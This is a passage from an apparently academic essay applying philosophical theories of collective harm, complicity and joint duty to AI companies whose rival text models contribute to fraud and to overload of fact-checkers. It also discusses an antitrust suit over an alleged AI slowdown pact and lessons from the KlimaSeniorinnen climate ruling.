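2. An act is wrong only if we can expect it to cause harm that somebody experiences.
3. Many acts can together cause such harm even though no single one changes what anyone experiences.
4. Each act that contributes to the harm is wrong.

Kagan rejects the third claim, while Parfit rejects the first with his principle about sets of acts. Spiekermann also rejects the first, but asks what an act could cause together with other acts that people may perform. A company deciding whether to release a model would then have to consider the harm the model could do together with those its rivals are likely to release. But almost any act could do harm in combination with enough others, so the account must limit which combinations count.

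*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (Chappell 2021) argues that the whole problem rests on five mistakes. The first is to treat a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance at all. The second is to say that a system ignores small changes even though it responds to large ones, which consist of many small ones. The third is to generalise from the first step in a series, which may be unlike the later steps. The fourth is to think that a precise scale is vague because words such as "healthy" are vague. The fifth is to confuse a trigger whose position depends on luck with a trigger that doesn't exist.

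Chappell's list is a good reply to the claim that a release can't make a difference to fraud. A person either loses their savings or doesn't, so fraud has triggers, even if nobody can tell which message will succeed. Damage to trust or to the variety of writing is more like the pain in Parfit's case, since no single article may make readers stop trusting what they read. Nefsky's objection is stronger here, but it shows only that one article may make no difference, not that a model which writes millions of them makes none.

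### Whose right does a small contribution infringe?

Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that this problem troubles rights theorists as well as people who judge acts by their consequences. Suppose a shopper buys a product made in a cruel way, and the purchase has no effect on how much the factory produces. The shopper hasn't added to anyone's suffering or to the factory's profits, so it is hard to name anyone whose right the shopper infringed.

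One answer is that people can infringe a right without doing noticeable harm. Vance (2025) gives the example of a Peeping Tom whose victim never finds out. The torturers might wrong their victim in a similar way, since each sends current through his body without permission. Budolfson accepts that a person who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without that person.

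This answer works for rights over a person's body, home or private life, where even a small intrusion needs permission. It doesn't help a reader who loses time to poor AI text, because nobody needs her permission to publish it. Her complaint is entirely about the effects on her, so if one company's effect is too small for her to notice, she has no other grounds for complaint against that company.

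Another answer appeals to complicity, the idea that it is wrong to take part in a harmful system even if you add nothing to the harm. Budolfson thinks this counts far too many acts as wrong. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and nearly everything in a shop arrived by a vehicle that burns fuel. If taking part in such a system were always seriously wrong, almost every purchase would be too.

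Budolfson proposes that complicity is worse the more essential the harm is to the act. If criminals control the avocado trade, buying an avocado need not be seriously wrong, because people could grow and sell the same avocados without crime. It would be much worse to buy a skin cream whose main ingredient can be obtained only by killing innocent people, even if one victim provides enough for 100,000 bottles and one purchase makes no difference.

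On this view, releasing a general text model is more like buying the avocado, because the model can help people write letters or check code without anyone committing fraud. A model designed and advertised for writing scam messages would be more like the cream. But the proposal gives little guidance about scale, because fraud is no more essential to a general model that contributes to the ruin of 20,000 people than to one that contributes to the ruin of twenty.

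The proposal also doesn't clearly give anyone a claim-right. Budolfson introduces it by saying that some acts are objectionable even if they violate nobody's rights, but also suggests that it could help to show that such acts breach the constraint against harming people. Either way, we would still have to explain why a particular fraud victim has a complaint against the developer, and not just why the release was wrong.

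### How much one developer contributes

Philosophers who write about small contributions usually have in mind a driver, a voter or a shopper. A leading AI company's contribution is much larger. In the invented case, its share of the fraud losses is twenty people's savings every year, or $1 million at $50,000 each. Venkatesh cites an estimate by the philosopher John Broome that a drive in an SUV does about $1 of expected harm to the climate, so the company's yearly share would match the harm from about a million such drives.

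It also matters what we count as one act. Spiekermann notes that a short drive may have no perceptible effect, while the same person's emissions over a year do have one. Similarly, nearly every scam message or junk article seems harmless when considered alone. But the company decides whether to release a model that will write millions of texts, so we should judge the release by the expected effects of all those texts together.

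The company's excuse is strongest for the time that readers lose. The company's share of that loss is two minutes a year for each person, or about a third of a second a day, which readers might well not notice. But even if we ignore that loss, the company's share still includes the twenty fraud victims. The excuse works better for someone who publishes a slightly modified model that a few hundred people will use.

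Expected difference still has a problem with repeated acts. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and flies often, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives or travels. If Ms. Green makes a rare hiking trip that produces the same emissions and as much pleasure as one of Ms. Lavish's drives, expected difference gives the same verdict on both trips. It would also treat a company's tenth careless release in a year like another developer's only one, if the harms and benefits were the same. People who think the company's record matters need another way to explain why.

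### If rivals would release anyway

Venkatesh argues that pre-emption is a separate problem, which remains even if Kagan is right about small effects. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist, can take a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks nobody should do this work, but if he refuses, another chemist will do it just as well. The job may have a very large effect, so George can't call his contribution small. But his taking it makes no difference to what happens, and the expected difference is also zero because somebody is certain to take the job.

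The pre-emption excuse doesn't depend on any of Chappell's five fallacies. Someone who uses it may have correctly predicted what somebody else would do, without ignoring small chances or misunderstanding vague words.

In the invented case, pre-emption cuts the company's twenty victims to a marginal difference of two. Each of the three figures for victims measures something different:

| Victims per year | What the figure measures | Who relies on it |
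|---|---|---|
| 100 | The harm that all five releases do together | Parfit, Spiekermann |
| 20 | The harm in which this company's model plays a part | People who think causing harm matters even if someone else would have caused it |
| 2 | The harm that would not have happened without this release | Kagan and others who judge acts by the difference they make |

Kagan warns against simply dividing a total by the number of people who contributed. Suppose five people save 25 lives together, but four would have been enough. If the fifth person could save someone else by leaving, they should leave, because the other four will save all 25 anyway. But crediting each of the five with five lives makes it seem that the fifth does more good by staying.

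The figure of twenty is more than an accounting share of this kind, however, because fraudsters in the invented case did use this company's model on twenty of the victims, even though investigators can't tell which twenty. The figure of two measures how much the company could have improved things by holding back. We need both figures, because twenty matters more for deciding who should pay the victims and two matters more for deciding whether holding back would help.

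A company that prefers the smaller figure has to use it consistently. Rivals would have replaced 90% of the benefit as well as 90% of the harm. If we again count the loss of one person's savings as 20,000 hours, we get:

- **By share:** 100 million hours saved against 3.7 million lost, or about 27 to 1.
- **By marginal difference:** 10 million hours saved against 373,000 lost, again about 27 to 1.
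- **Mixing the two:** 100 million hours saved against 373,000 lost, or about 268 to 1.

Pre-emption reduces the difference the release makes, but it doesn't improve the balance of good and harm. The last calculation overstates the release's value by a factor of ten.

Pre-emption does change how we should judge precautions. Suppose a safeguard would stop half of the frauds that people commit with this company's model. If the fraudsters gave up, the safeguard would protect ten people a year, which would justify taking up to 36 seconds of each user's time, given the company's 20 million users. If 90% of them switched to other models, it would protect only one person a year and justify taking only 3.6 seconds. Someone who cares only about the difference a safeguard makes would therefore reject many safeguards that the company ought to adopt if it were the only one in the market.

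All of this depends on the 90% figure, which is an assumption. In the chicken market, the estimate of 0.76 implies that other changes in the market cancel out about 24% of the effect of extra purchases. If rivals replaced only 24% of the company's harm, its marginal difference would be about fifteen victims instead of two. The two markets work differently, so the chicken figure is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that a competitive market need not cancel out nearly all of an effect.

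The excuse also depends on timing. If rivals need a year to build an equally capable model, withholding the release would prevent any harm that depends on those capabilities during that year. The excuse is therefore strongest for a company that is catching up, and it weakens as a company's lead over its rivals grows.

The marginal difference can even be negative. Venkatesh notes that another chemist might do more dangerous research than George would. Similarly, suppose that rivals' models have weaker safeguards, so the people who switch to them cause 20% more fraud than we assumed. Holding back would then replace the company's twenty frauds a year with 21.6, adding 1.6 victims. This would be a good reason to release the model, but the company would need evidence that its rivals are more careless, because each of the five companies has an obvious motive to believe this about the other four.

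### If all five companies say the same

Suppose each of the five companies says it made a difference to only two victims. Each is correct in this invented case, but together their claims cover only ten of the 100 victims. If each company compensated only the victims it made a difference to, the fund would receive $500,000 a year to cover losses of $5 million.

If all five companies held back, and nobody else could supply a similar model, all 100 people would keep their savings. The first company to hold back prevents two losses, so the next four must together prevent the other 98, an average of 24.5 each. The first has so little effect only because the other four still release their models. Concluding from this that releases in general do little harm would be the mistake about first steps that Chappell describes.

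The murder of Julius Caesar raises the same problem. If a person harms someone only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, then Brutus did not harm Caesar, because the other assassins would have killed him anyway (Tomlin 2022). The same is true of every other assassin, so on this view nobody harmed Caesar.

This doesn't show that any one company is wrong about the effects of its own decision. If its rivals will release their models whatever it does, it can protect only two people by holding back. Budolfson gives the example of a stampede that will kill bystanders unless everyone stops. There is almost no chance that everyone will, and anyone who stops alone will be trampled without helping anybody. It would be best if everyone stopped, but it doesn't follow that any one person should stop alone. An AI company that holds back may lose customers, but that is a much weaker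 excuse for going ahead than the danger of being trampled.

The companies are also partly responsible for the situation they use as an excuse. Each says it must release its system because the others will, and each helps make this true for the others. Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry. A manufacturer that improves conditions for workers may lose orders to a harsher competitor, so every firm can say that the same harm would continue without it.

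Some rivals might also hold back if a leading company did, in which case that company's marginal difference could be much larger than two. Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about a good outcome without making the difference, as long as the outcome is still undecided and may depend on how many people act that way. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) illustrates the limits of this idea with people scooping water out of a sinking ship. The scooping is superfluous if infallible pumps are about to save the ship anyway.

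By Nefsky's test, one company's restraint can help if the others might join it, but is pointless if they certainly won't. Asker doubts that Nefsky's account can always provide a reason strong enough to outweigh a person's convenience. But it does explain why a company should find out whether its rivals are willing to hold back before it treats their releases as inevitable. (If they are willing, the five may have a duty to act jointly.)

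### Does being replaceable cancel a right?

A rights theorist can say that George's excuse is irrelevant. If someone has a claim-right that you not poison them, you owe them that duty even if someone else plans to poison them. They can release you from it, and in an emergency something else may outweigh it. Thomson's Charles example, in which you may not kill one person even to prevent five killings, supports this. If you may not infringe a right to prevent several worse acts by others, you can hardly infringe it just because someone else would do the same.

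The case against the company is stronger still because its rivals would not have harmed exactly the same people. If it had withheld its model, fraudsters would have used other models to write different messages, often to different people. A few of its twenty victims might have lost their savings anyway, perhaps because they believe almost any message from a bank, but most would probably have been spared. The replacement frauds would have had about eighteen victims in total, most of them other people. Withholding the model would therefore have reduced the number of victims by only about two, yet nearly twenty people could truthfully say that they would have kept their savings if the company had not released it.

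This matters because rights belong to individuals, whatever the total harm. We wouldn't excuse a driver who injures a pedestrian because another driver would otherwise have injured somebody else. But the argument doesn't help readers who lose time to poor text. They are mostly the same people whichever company's model is on the market, so each would get back only 12 seconds a year.

A victim has a complaint against the company only if the model played a real part in the fraud. It isn't enough that she would have escaped the fraud without the release. Someone who delays a fraudster for a minute by asking for directions may also change who the next victim is, but surely doesn't wrong that victim. Nefsky discusses a similar effect in the weather, where a trivial disturbance could move a storm from one place to another but is as likely to do good as harm.

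Two accounts of harming draw this line in different places. *What it means for an event to harm*, a 2024 paper in *Law and Philosophy*, contrasts the traditional view, that an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it, with the causal view, that an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off. The causal view can count each assassin's blow as harming Caesar even though the others would have killed him anyway. It can also exclude the person who asked for directions, if changing someone's luck doesn't count as causing the loss. On this view, the company's part in the twenty frauds matters even where a rival would have taken its place.

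Raz's test for rights is less favourable to the victims, because it requires a duty to make a significant difference to the right-holder's interest. With four rivals in the market, a duty to withhold the model would lower each person's risk by only 1 in 50 million. But if we apply the test to one agent at a time, a person with two would-be poisoners might have no right against either, since stopping one wouldn't save her. That can't be correct. It seems better to ask what difference it would make if everyone with the duty fulfilled it. In the invented case, that would prevent all 100 losses.

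Even so, pre-emption doesn't settle whether the company infringed a right. That depends on whether exposing people to a 1 in 5 million risk was an infringement to begin with. If it was, a rival's willingness to impose the same risk doesn't cancel it, though it may affect whether the infringement was justified. A rival could provide the user benefits that would justify the infringement just as readily as it could cause the harm.

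### When small harms interact

The invented case assumes that five models do five times as much harm as one. This assumption could fail if the harms interact. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that a catastrophe could build up from smaller disruptions that interact and make institutions less able to recover, until a modest shock causes a collapse. Most discussions of AI catastrophe concern the other type, a single decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

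Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation by AI systems has polluted the information supply so badly that rational public debate is barely possible. Insecure household devices let criminals attack power grids, surveillance makes citizens afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who can't agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on a response to an attack.

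This thought experiment gives no estimate of how likely civilisation is to collapse. But the same mechanism can work on a much smaller scale. Suppose that fact-checkers can investigate 1,000 doubtful claims a day and that each of five models produces 220. With four models there are 880 claims, and the fact-checkers investigate them all. The fifth model brings the total to 1,100, so 100 claims a day go unchecked, or 36,500 a year.

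| Models on the market | Claims per day | Unchecked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 0 |
| 2 | 440 | 0 |
| 3 | 660 | 0 |
| 4 | 880 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,100 | 100 |

The first four releases add no unchecked claims and the fifth adds 100, so no release adds the average of 20 per model. Once all five are on the market, removing any one of them would clear the whole backlog, if its users didn't switch to the others. Each company's marginal difference is then 100, and the five differences add up to 500, five times the actual harm. Since marginal differences add up to much more than the total here and added up to much less with pre-emption, they are an unreliable way to divide responsibility.

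The fact-checkers' spare time is a buffer, like Richard's unsold T-shirts. Budolfson uses buffers to explain why one more purchase may have no effect, but a buffer can run out. Each of the first four releases used up the spare time needed to check 220 claims, though no claim went unchecked. A regulator who measured only the harm from each new release would have approved all four and then blamed the fifth company for all the unchecked claims.

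Interactions could make the damage grow even faster. If readers notice that many claims go unchecked, they may stop trusting the fact-checkers, who may then lose the donations that fund them. Their capacity would fall below 1,000 claims, so even four models might be too many, and removing the fifth would no longer repair the damage. But once readers have stopped trusting a source altogether, a sixth model may have little trust left to destroy, and its developer could truthfully say that the release made no difference.

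Researchers don't yet know whether AI text damages the shared information supply steadily or suddenly, once the volume passes some limit. STOC's organisers changed their rules when submissions roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewing has such a limit, although a conference, unlike the web, can cap submissions. If there are such limits, the first companies to approach them have harmed nobody yet, so it is hard to name a person whose right they have infringed. But they have used up the capacity that would have made the next release harmless.

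## Duties that developers hold together

A rights theorist can accept that no single release violates anyone's rights and still say that the five companies violate people's rights together. Suppose five people lean against a door to keep a woman in a room, and any four of them are heavy enough to hold it shut. Each of the five can truthfully say, "She would have been stuck even if I hadn't helped." But they planned it together, so it seems right to say that together they violated her right to leave.

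The plan is a large part of why we say the five acted together. If they were strangers at a crowded party who happened to lean on the same door, unaware of anyone behind it, we would hesitate to say they had done anything together. Companies that release rival models have no common plan, but unlike the strangers, they know what the others are doing.

### What a group needs before it can owe anything

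A duty needs someone who can carry it out. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, the political theorist Elizabeth Kahn uses Tracy Isaacs's account of two kinds of group that can be morally responsible for what they do. An organisation has a way of making decisions and members who knowingly join it. A goal-oriented collective needs no formal structure, but its members share a goal and adjust their actions to one another, like passers-by who lift a car off a cyclist. Kahn's example is herders who will ruin a common pasture if they graze too many sheep on it. They form neither kind of group, because each is busy with their own flock.

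The five AI companies are in much the same position. Each is an organisation, but they have no procedure for making decisions together, and they compete for customers. They do respond to one another, but two shops that keep cutting their prices to compete also do that without acting together.

Some philosophers think that even a loose group can have a duty if that duty rests on the duties of its members. Andrić, in a paper in Campbell and Torpman's *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), warns that this reasoning can be circular. Suppose we say that consumers as a group must cut emissions because each consumer must help to organise the group. If someone asks why each must help, we can't answer that the group has a duty to cut emissions, since that is what we set out to explain. Nor can we answer that the group would have a duty once it was organised, just as the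 fact that a promise would create a duty is no reason to make the promise.

So the rights theorist has to find a reason for each company to act that doesn't already assume a duty of the group.

### Kutz on taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz looks for this reason in people's intentions. In *Complicity* (2000), he holds that people act together when each has a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do their part in achieving a collective goal. Hormio, in another paper in the same collection, illustrates this with a village whose 100 residents each give a cup of rice a week to feed their poorer neighbours. Ninety-nine cups would be enough, but each donor still gives one to help feed the neighbours. For Kutz, even donors who give only because everyone else does would count as acting together, as long as they see themselves as contributing.

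The same goes for harm. A person's own intention to take part makes them accountable for what the group does. If Parfit's torturers all work for one organisation, each is accountable for the torture, not just for turning the dial one notch.

Kutz's account works well within a company but badly between rivals. An engineer who builds the payment page for a model designed for scams shares responsibility for the scams, even though the page itself deceives nobody. The five companies, however, are competitors, and each would welcome the closure of the other four. Knowing that others are releasing similar models doesn't give a company a common goal with them. Kutz's account would apply if the five jointly paid for a campaign against labelling rules. Each would then share responsibility for the campaign, however small its contribution.

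### Whether taking part matters if it doesn't help

Even in a joint project, taking part may not give anyone a reason to act. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, returns to the donors who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men. A donor might ask why she should bother if her pint will relieve nobody's thirst. Kutz can reply that she would be doing her part. But pouring in the water seems to be her part only if it could help, which is what she doubts. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, she could express that by holding up a banner instead and keep the water.

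Wieland and van Oeveren try to avoid both problems by leaving intentions out. On their account, people participate in a harm if they add to whatever causes it and enough others do the same. This fits rival companies much better, because a company that adds to the AI text on the web participates in any harm that text causes, whatever the company intended. By the same reasoning, a roofer who has one AI-written web page also participates.

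Nefsky replies with the example of a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Suppose someone has put in ten dollars to feed two starving hikers. Another dollar would add to the money in the machine, but the hikers would still get two bars, so there seems to be no moral reason to put it in. If adding a pint of water seems different, that is probably because we suspect the pint might help.

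Nefsky seems right about what people should do next. A company with a fraud problem can't fulfill its duty by sponsoring a fraud awareness week. But her argument concerns harm that people could still prevent, and participation may matter more when we ask who should answer for harm already done. Either way, the companies are unlike the donor with a pint, because each of their models plays a part in ruining twenty people a year.

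Hormio accepts that taking part can't settle what to do on every occasion, so she looks at patterns. A villager might sing about the virtues of giving rice one week instead of giving any, but someone who does this every week has stopped contributing. This helps explain why a company's tenth careless release looks worse than another developer's only one. The expected difference each release makes could not explain that. However, Hormio's reason is that ignoring what we do together damages our integrity. Even if companies have something like integrity, this explains what is wrong with the company but not what it owes a person who has lost her savings.

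### Kahn's argument for two duties

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, begins with the people at risk. An essentially aggregative harm comes from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm we can attribute to each act. Kahn uses a contractualist test, but without the usual ban on adding up different people's burdens. She also compares duties by what would happen if most people complied and some didn't. The argument goes roughly like this:

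1. Other people's combined acts can foreseeably destroy interests that matter a great deal. A morality that gave nobody a duty to prevent this would leave people badly exposed.
2. People can reasonably reject a set of duties only if some alternative is better, all things considered.
3. Morality could ban every kind of act that sometimes combines with others to do harm. This asks too much. Affluent people could never move to a working-class area, because too many such moves drive out poorer residents.
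4. It could ask only the smallest group able to prevent the harm to hold back, as Parfit suggested. This restricts fewer people, but it fails as soon as one of them ignores it.
5. It could ask everyone to hold back from acts of the relevant kind while the harm is likely but still avoidable. This idea, which Kahn takes from Nefsky, is fairer and copes better with people who don't comply. But it can cost people a lot, with no assurance that enough others will join in.
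6. An institution with authority can usually prevent the harm more cheaply, divide the costs more fairly and give people confidence that others will comply. People therefore have a duty to help build and maintain one.
7. Building it takes time. If serious harm is close, people must also hold back in the meantime.

Kahn tests Parfit's principle with an example about a lake. Twenty people release chemical A into it, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. The smallest group that could prevent this is the twenty who release A, but if even one of them keeps releasing it, the six people still die. It also seems unfair to single out the twenty when the other seventy acted in the same way. The overloaded fact-checkers present a worse problem, because any one of the five companies could clear their backlog by withdrawing,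 and Parfit's principle doesn't determine which one should.

The duty to build an institution is open-ended. People have to find out what might work, join or start organisations, press governments to act and adjust to what others do. Kahn thinks the duty to hold back ends once an adequate institution is running, but people must still obey its rules and check that it works.

In the earlier paper, Kahn compares joining a grazing agreement to taking precautions before a firework display. Joining is part of a duty not to harm others, so we can ask more of the herders than of bystanders. We can't ask them to remove their sheep, because then they couldn't feed their families. A company that delays a release has a much weaker excuse. But its users would also lose 100 million hours a year, so in the invented case the duty to hold back probably requires safeguards rather than withdrawing the model.

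The sixth step depends on institutions being better than what they replace. Kahn admits that governments abuse their power, and asks for careful design and accountability. These safeguards matter even more when an institution governs text rather than sheep, because a body that controls what models may write has some control over what people may publish.

### Young on unjust structures

Iris Marion Young reached a similar conclusion about the clothing industry and other unjust structures. In one of her examples, a single mother in an American city is at risk of homelessness. Landlords' policies, zoning decisions, government rules and common attitudes all contribute to that risk, and most of the people involved may be acting normally. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain such a structure shares a responsibility to change it by organising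 with others. This forward-looking responsibility concerns what they should do now rather than how much blame they deserve.

Kahn agrees that political organisation is the best response, but worries that making people responsible for the outcome could lead us to judge them by results they can't achieve alone. She instead gives each person a duty to take suitable steps. A company that pressed hard for a labelling law would have done its duty even if the legislature voted the law down. But such steps are easy to fake. A company can attend every meeting about standards while quietly making sure that no standard is adopted.

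### Whether profiting from harm adds to the duty

The companies may have greater duties because they earn money from their models. Young thought that people who gain from an unjust structure can have a greater responsibility to change it. Kahn lists beneficiaries among those who might bear the duty to organise, but does not settle who bears it.

One of Hormio's examples is useful here, though she doesn't discuss financial gain in particular. The 10,000 inhabitants of an island draw water from wells, and each time someone pumps, a little gas flows into a large container. If they pump too much, the container will eventually explode. In a later version, they dig safe wells that need much harder pumping, but many islanders keep using the old ones, which are more convenient. This gain doesn't seem to create their duty to avoid causing an explosion, since they would have that duty even if the old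 wells were no easier to use. But it does affect how well they can defend their choice. Someone too frail to use the new wells has a decent excuse for using the old ones, while everybody else has a poor one.

Gain is also a bad measure of what a company owes. Suppose 100 fraudsters each pay the company $240 a year for access to its model. If the company gave up all that revenue, it would pay $24,000, while its twenty victims lose $1 million. By this measure, a company that lost money on every customer would owe nothing. The measure would also make firms that sell AI detectors pay for an unreliable web because they profit from it, which would be odd.

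Profit seems to strengthen a duty that a company already has, because it makes precautions easier to afford. Profit matters more in its own right when the company knows where the money comes from. For example, a company that has identified fraudsters' accounts and keeps charging them gets part of its income from fraud.

### Safeguards, labels, checks and limits

In the invented case, a safeguard would stop half the frauds that people commit with one company's model, but 90% of the fraudsters would switch to a rival's model. Suppose they switch only to models without the safeguard and give up if every model has it.

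| Companies with the safeguard | Frauds it blocks | Frauds that move elsewhere | People it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The first of the five companies to adopt the safeguard protects one person a year, and the last protects another 46. If all five adopt it and have the same number of users, the safeguard can justifiably take ten times as much of each user's time as it could if only one company adopted it.

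This is a stronger argument for an institution than Kahn's own. She prefers general restraint to Parfit's principle partly because restraint can survive some non-compliance, but here a single company that refuses ruins almost the whole scheme. That company could be in another country, which is one reason to take seriously Kahn's suggestion in *Deontology and Essentially Aggregative Outcomes* that global problems need global institutions. Published weights are even harder to deal with, because no later agreement can control copies people have already downloaded.

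A shared labelling standard has a similar difficulty. Under such a standard, every company marks its model's output so that other people's software can recognise it. If only one company marks its text, customers who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to leave. Those customers have no obvious alternative if all five companies do it, although they can still rewrite the text.

Paying for verification is less fragile. The fact-checkers fall 100 claims short each day, so the five companies could cover the shortfall by each paying for 20 more checks a day. If four refused, the fifth could pay for all 100, which would be unfair to it but would still get the claims checked. Nobody would need to know which model produced which claim, and nobody's speech would be restricted. A common limit could also eliminate the shortfall by cutting each model's output from 220 claims to 200 a day, but the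 limit would need constant monitoring, and nobody knows where to set it for the real web.

### The obstacle of competition law

All these measures work best if rivals agree on them, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They ask for triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

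The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and asking the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. No court had ruled on the allegations when Stan wrote about them two days after the filing, and it is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

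The plaintiffs leave room for both of Kahn's duties. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do object to a private agreement between companies. Unfortunately, a company acting alone protects only one person in the table. The complaint itself cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

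A private agreement would also be a poor substitute for the institution Kahn has in mind. Customers would bear much of the cost without having a say, and the companies could use safety as a pretext for protecting their profits. Many people suspect this. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These are good reasons to keep the companies from writing the rules by themselves, but they don't show that the companies could do without common rules.

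The law may well treat a labelling standard differently from a common limit on output. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law, which would suit a labelling standard. A common limit on output is much closer to the kind of agreement the law forbids. Another expert cited a Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure and lost in 1978. On that expert's reading, the authorities arguably can't weigh a gain in safety against a loss of competition at all. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by contrast, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing routes leave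 more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

If the plaintiffs in the lawsuit are right, the companies shared a goal and adjusted their conduct to one another, so they were starting to look like one of Isaacs's goal-oriented collectives. Awkwardly, the same facts that would support the claim that rivals can have a joint duty would also help a lawyer show that they have an agreement.

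### What a victim could still claim

Kahn's duties might be directed. In her paper on the commons, she asks what the herders owe to one another and treats precautions as part of the duty not to harm. On this reading, each of the 100 million people has a claim-right that the company make reasonable efforts, alone and with its rivals, to prevent the harm. Because the right is only to an effort, a company that adopts the safeguard and does all it can to persuade the others hasn't breached this duty to the people who lose their savings because the others refuse. If the company does nothing, it wrongs every fraud victim, but it also wrongs their neighbours who lost nothing, since it owed them the same effort.

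When everyone has the same complaint, the duty may be a duty of justice owed to the public as a whole rather than to individuals. That would still explain why a careless company acts wrongly, and a government could still enforce the duty. But a fraud victim would have no more standing to complain than any other citizen, so she couldn't demand an apology or compensation on her own behalf.

The difference also affects which precautions are good enough. Suppose the companies can halve fraud overall with a safeguard that does nothing for recently widowed people, whom fraudsters find especially easy to deceive. The lower total might satisfy a duty to the public. But if the companies owe precautions to each person at risk, each widowed person can ask what the companies have done to protect them.

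An institution can create more definite rights than the ones that justified building it. If the five companies set up a compensation fund with a rule that it must pay anyone who loses their savings to AI-written fraud, the next victim will have a claim-right against the fund. She will have to show that AI wrote the message, but not whose model it was. Until the fund exists, Kahn's argument supports at most a right that the companies try to create it.

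## Proving a rights claim without a traceable cause: lessons from climate cases

Without a compensation fund, a fraud victim in the invented case has to sue a particular company, but she can't show whose model wrote the message. People who sue over climate change have a similar problem, because greenhouse gases from countless sources mix in the atmosphere and nobody can say whose emissions made a particular heatwave worse. Courts have decided many of these climate cases, so they are the fullest real test of how individual rights apply to a diffuse harm.

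### Four women and an association

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. Four older women had brought the case together with an association of more than 2,000 women, whose average age was 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. The applicants relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life.

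Only a victim of a violation can bring a case under the Convention, and nobody may sue purely in the public interest. This rule is hard to apply to climate change, which affects nearly everyone. If everyone counted as a victim, anybody could use the court to challenge a government's general policies, but too narrow a definition would let a government neglect its duties without answering to a court. The judges decided that an individual must show both intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold they called "especially high".

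None of the four women met it, since belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. Three submitted statements and medical records describing how heatwaves affected them. The court accepted that their quality of life had suffered, but found that none had a critical condition that sensible precautions couldn't relieve. The fourth had asthma but said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

The court nevertheless let the association sue. To do so, an association must be lawfully established, dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and able to represent them. It doesn't have to show that any of these people would qualify as a victim. The judges reasoned that climate cases are complicated and expensive, and that collective action may be the only way for the people who will suffer most in the future to be heard.

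A reader who loses two minutes a year to poor AI text would fail under these rules. The court has long rejected complaints about nuisances that are negligible compared with the ordinary hazards of city life. A fraud victim is in a much better position, because the judges said their strict test did not affect people complaining of a specific loss they had already suffered. An association of web readers might try to copy the Swiss women's association, but the court based its decision on the special features of climate change.

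### The "drop in the ocean" defence

Switzerland argued that its share of global emissions was small and that it could do little about the climate on its own. An AI company can make much the same argument about its release. The court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on what that state can do and not on what others do. The applicants didn't have to prove that action by Switzerland would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

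By this test, a company couldn't excuse its lack of safeguards by pointing to its four rivals. A safeguard that protects one person a year mitigates the harm, even if most of the fraudsters go elsewhere. But the court relied partly on climate treaties in which states had accepted different shares of a common task, and AI companies have no comparable agreement.

The judges then looked at what Switzerland had done. A 2011 law required emissions in 2020 to be 20% below their 1990 level, but between 2013 and 2020 they averaged only about 11% below it. Voters rejected a revised law in 2021. A stopgap measure covered the years to 2024 and a later law set targets from 2031, which left no targets for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland had also never worked out a carbon budget, the total amount it could still emit. The association estimated that, if everyone in the world had an equal share, Switzerland would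 use up its budget by about 2034 even with the cuts it planned.

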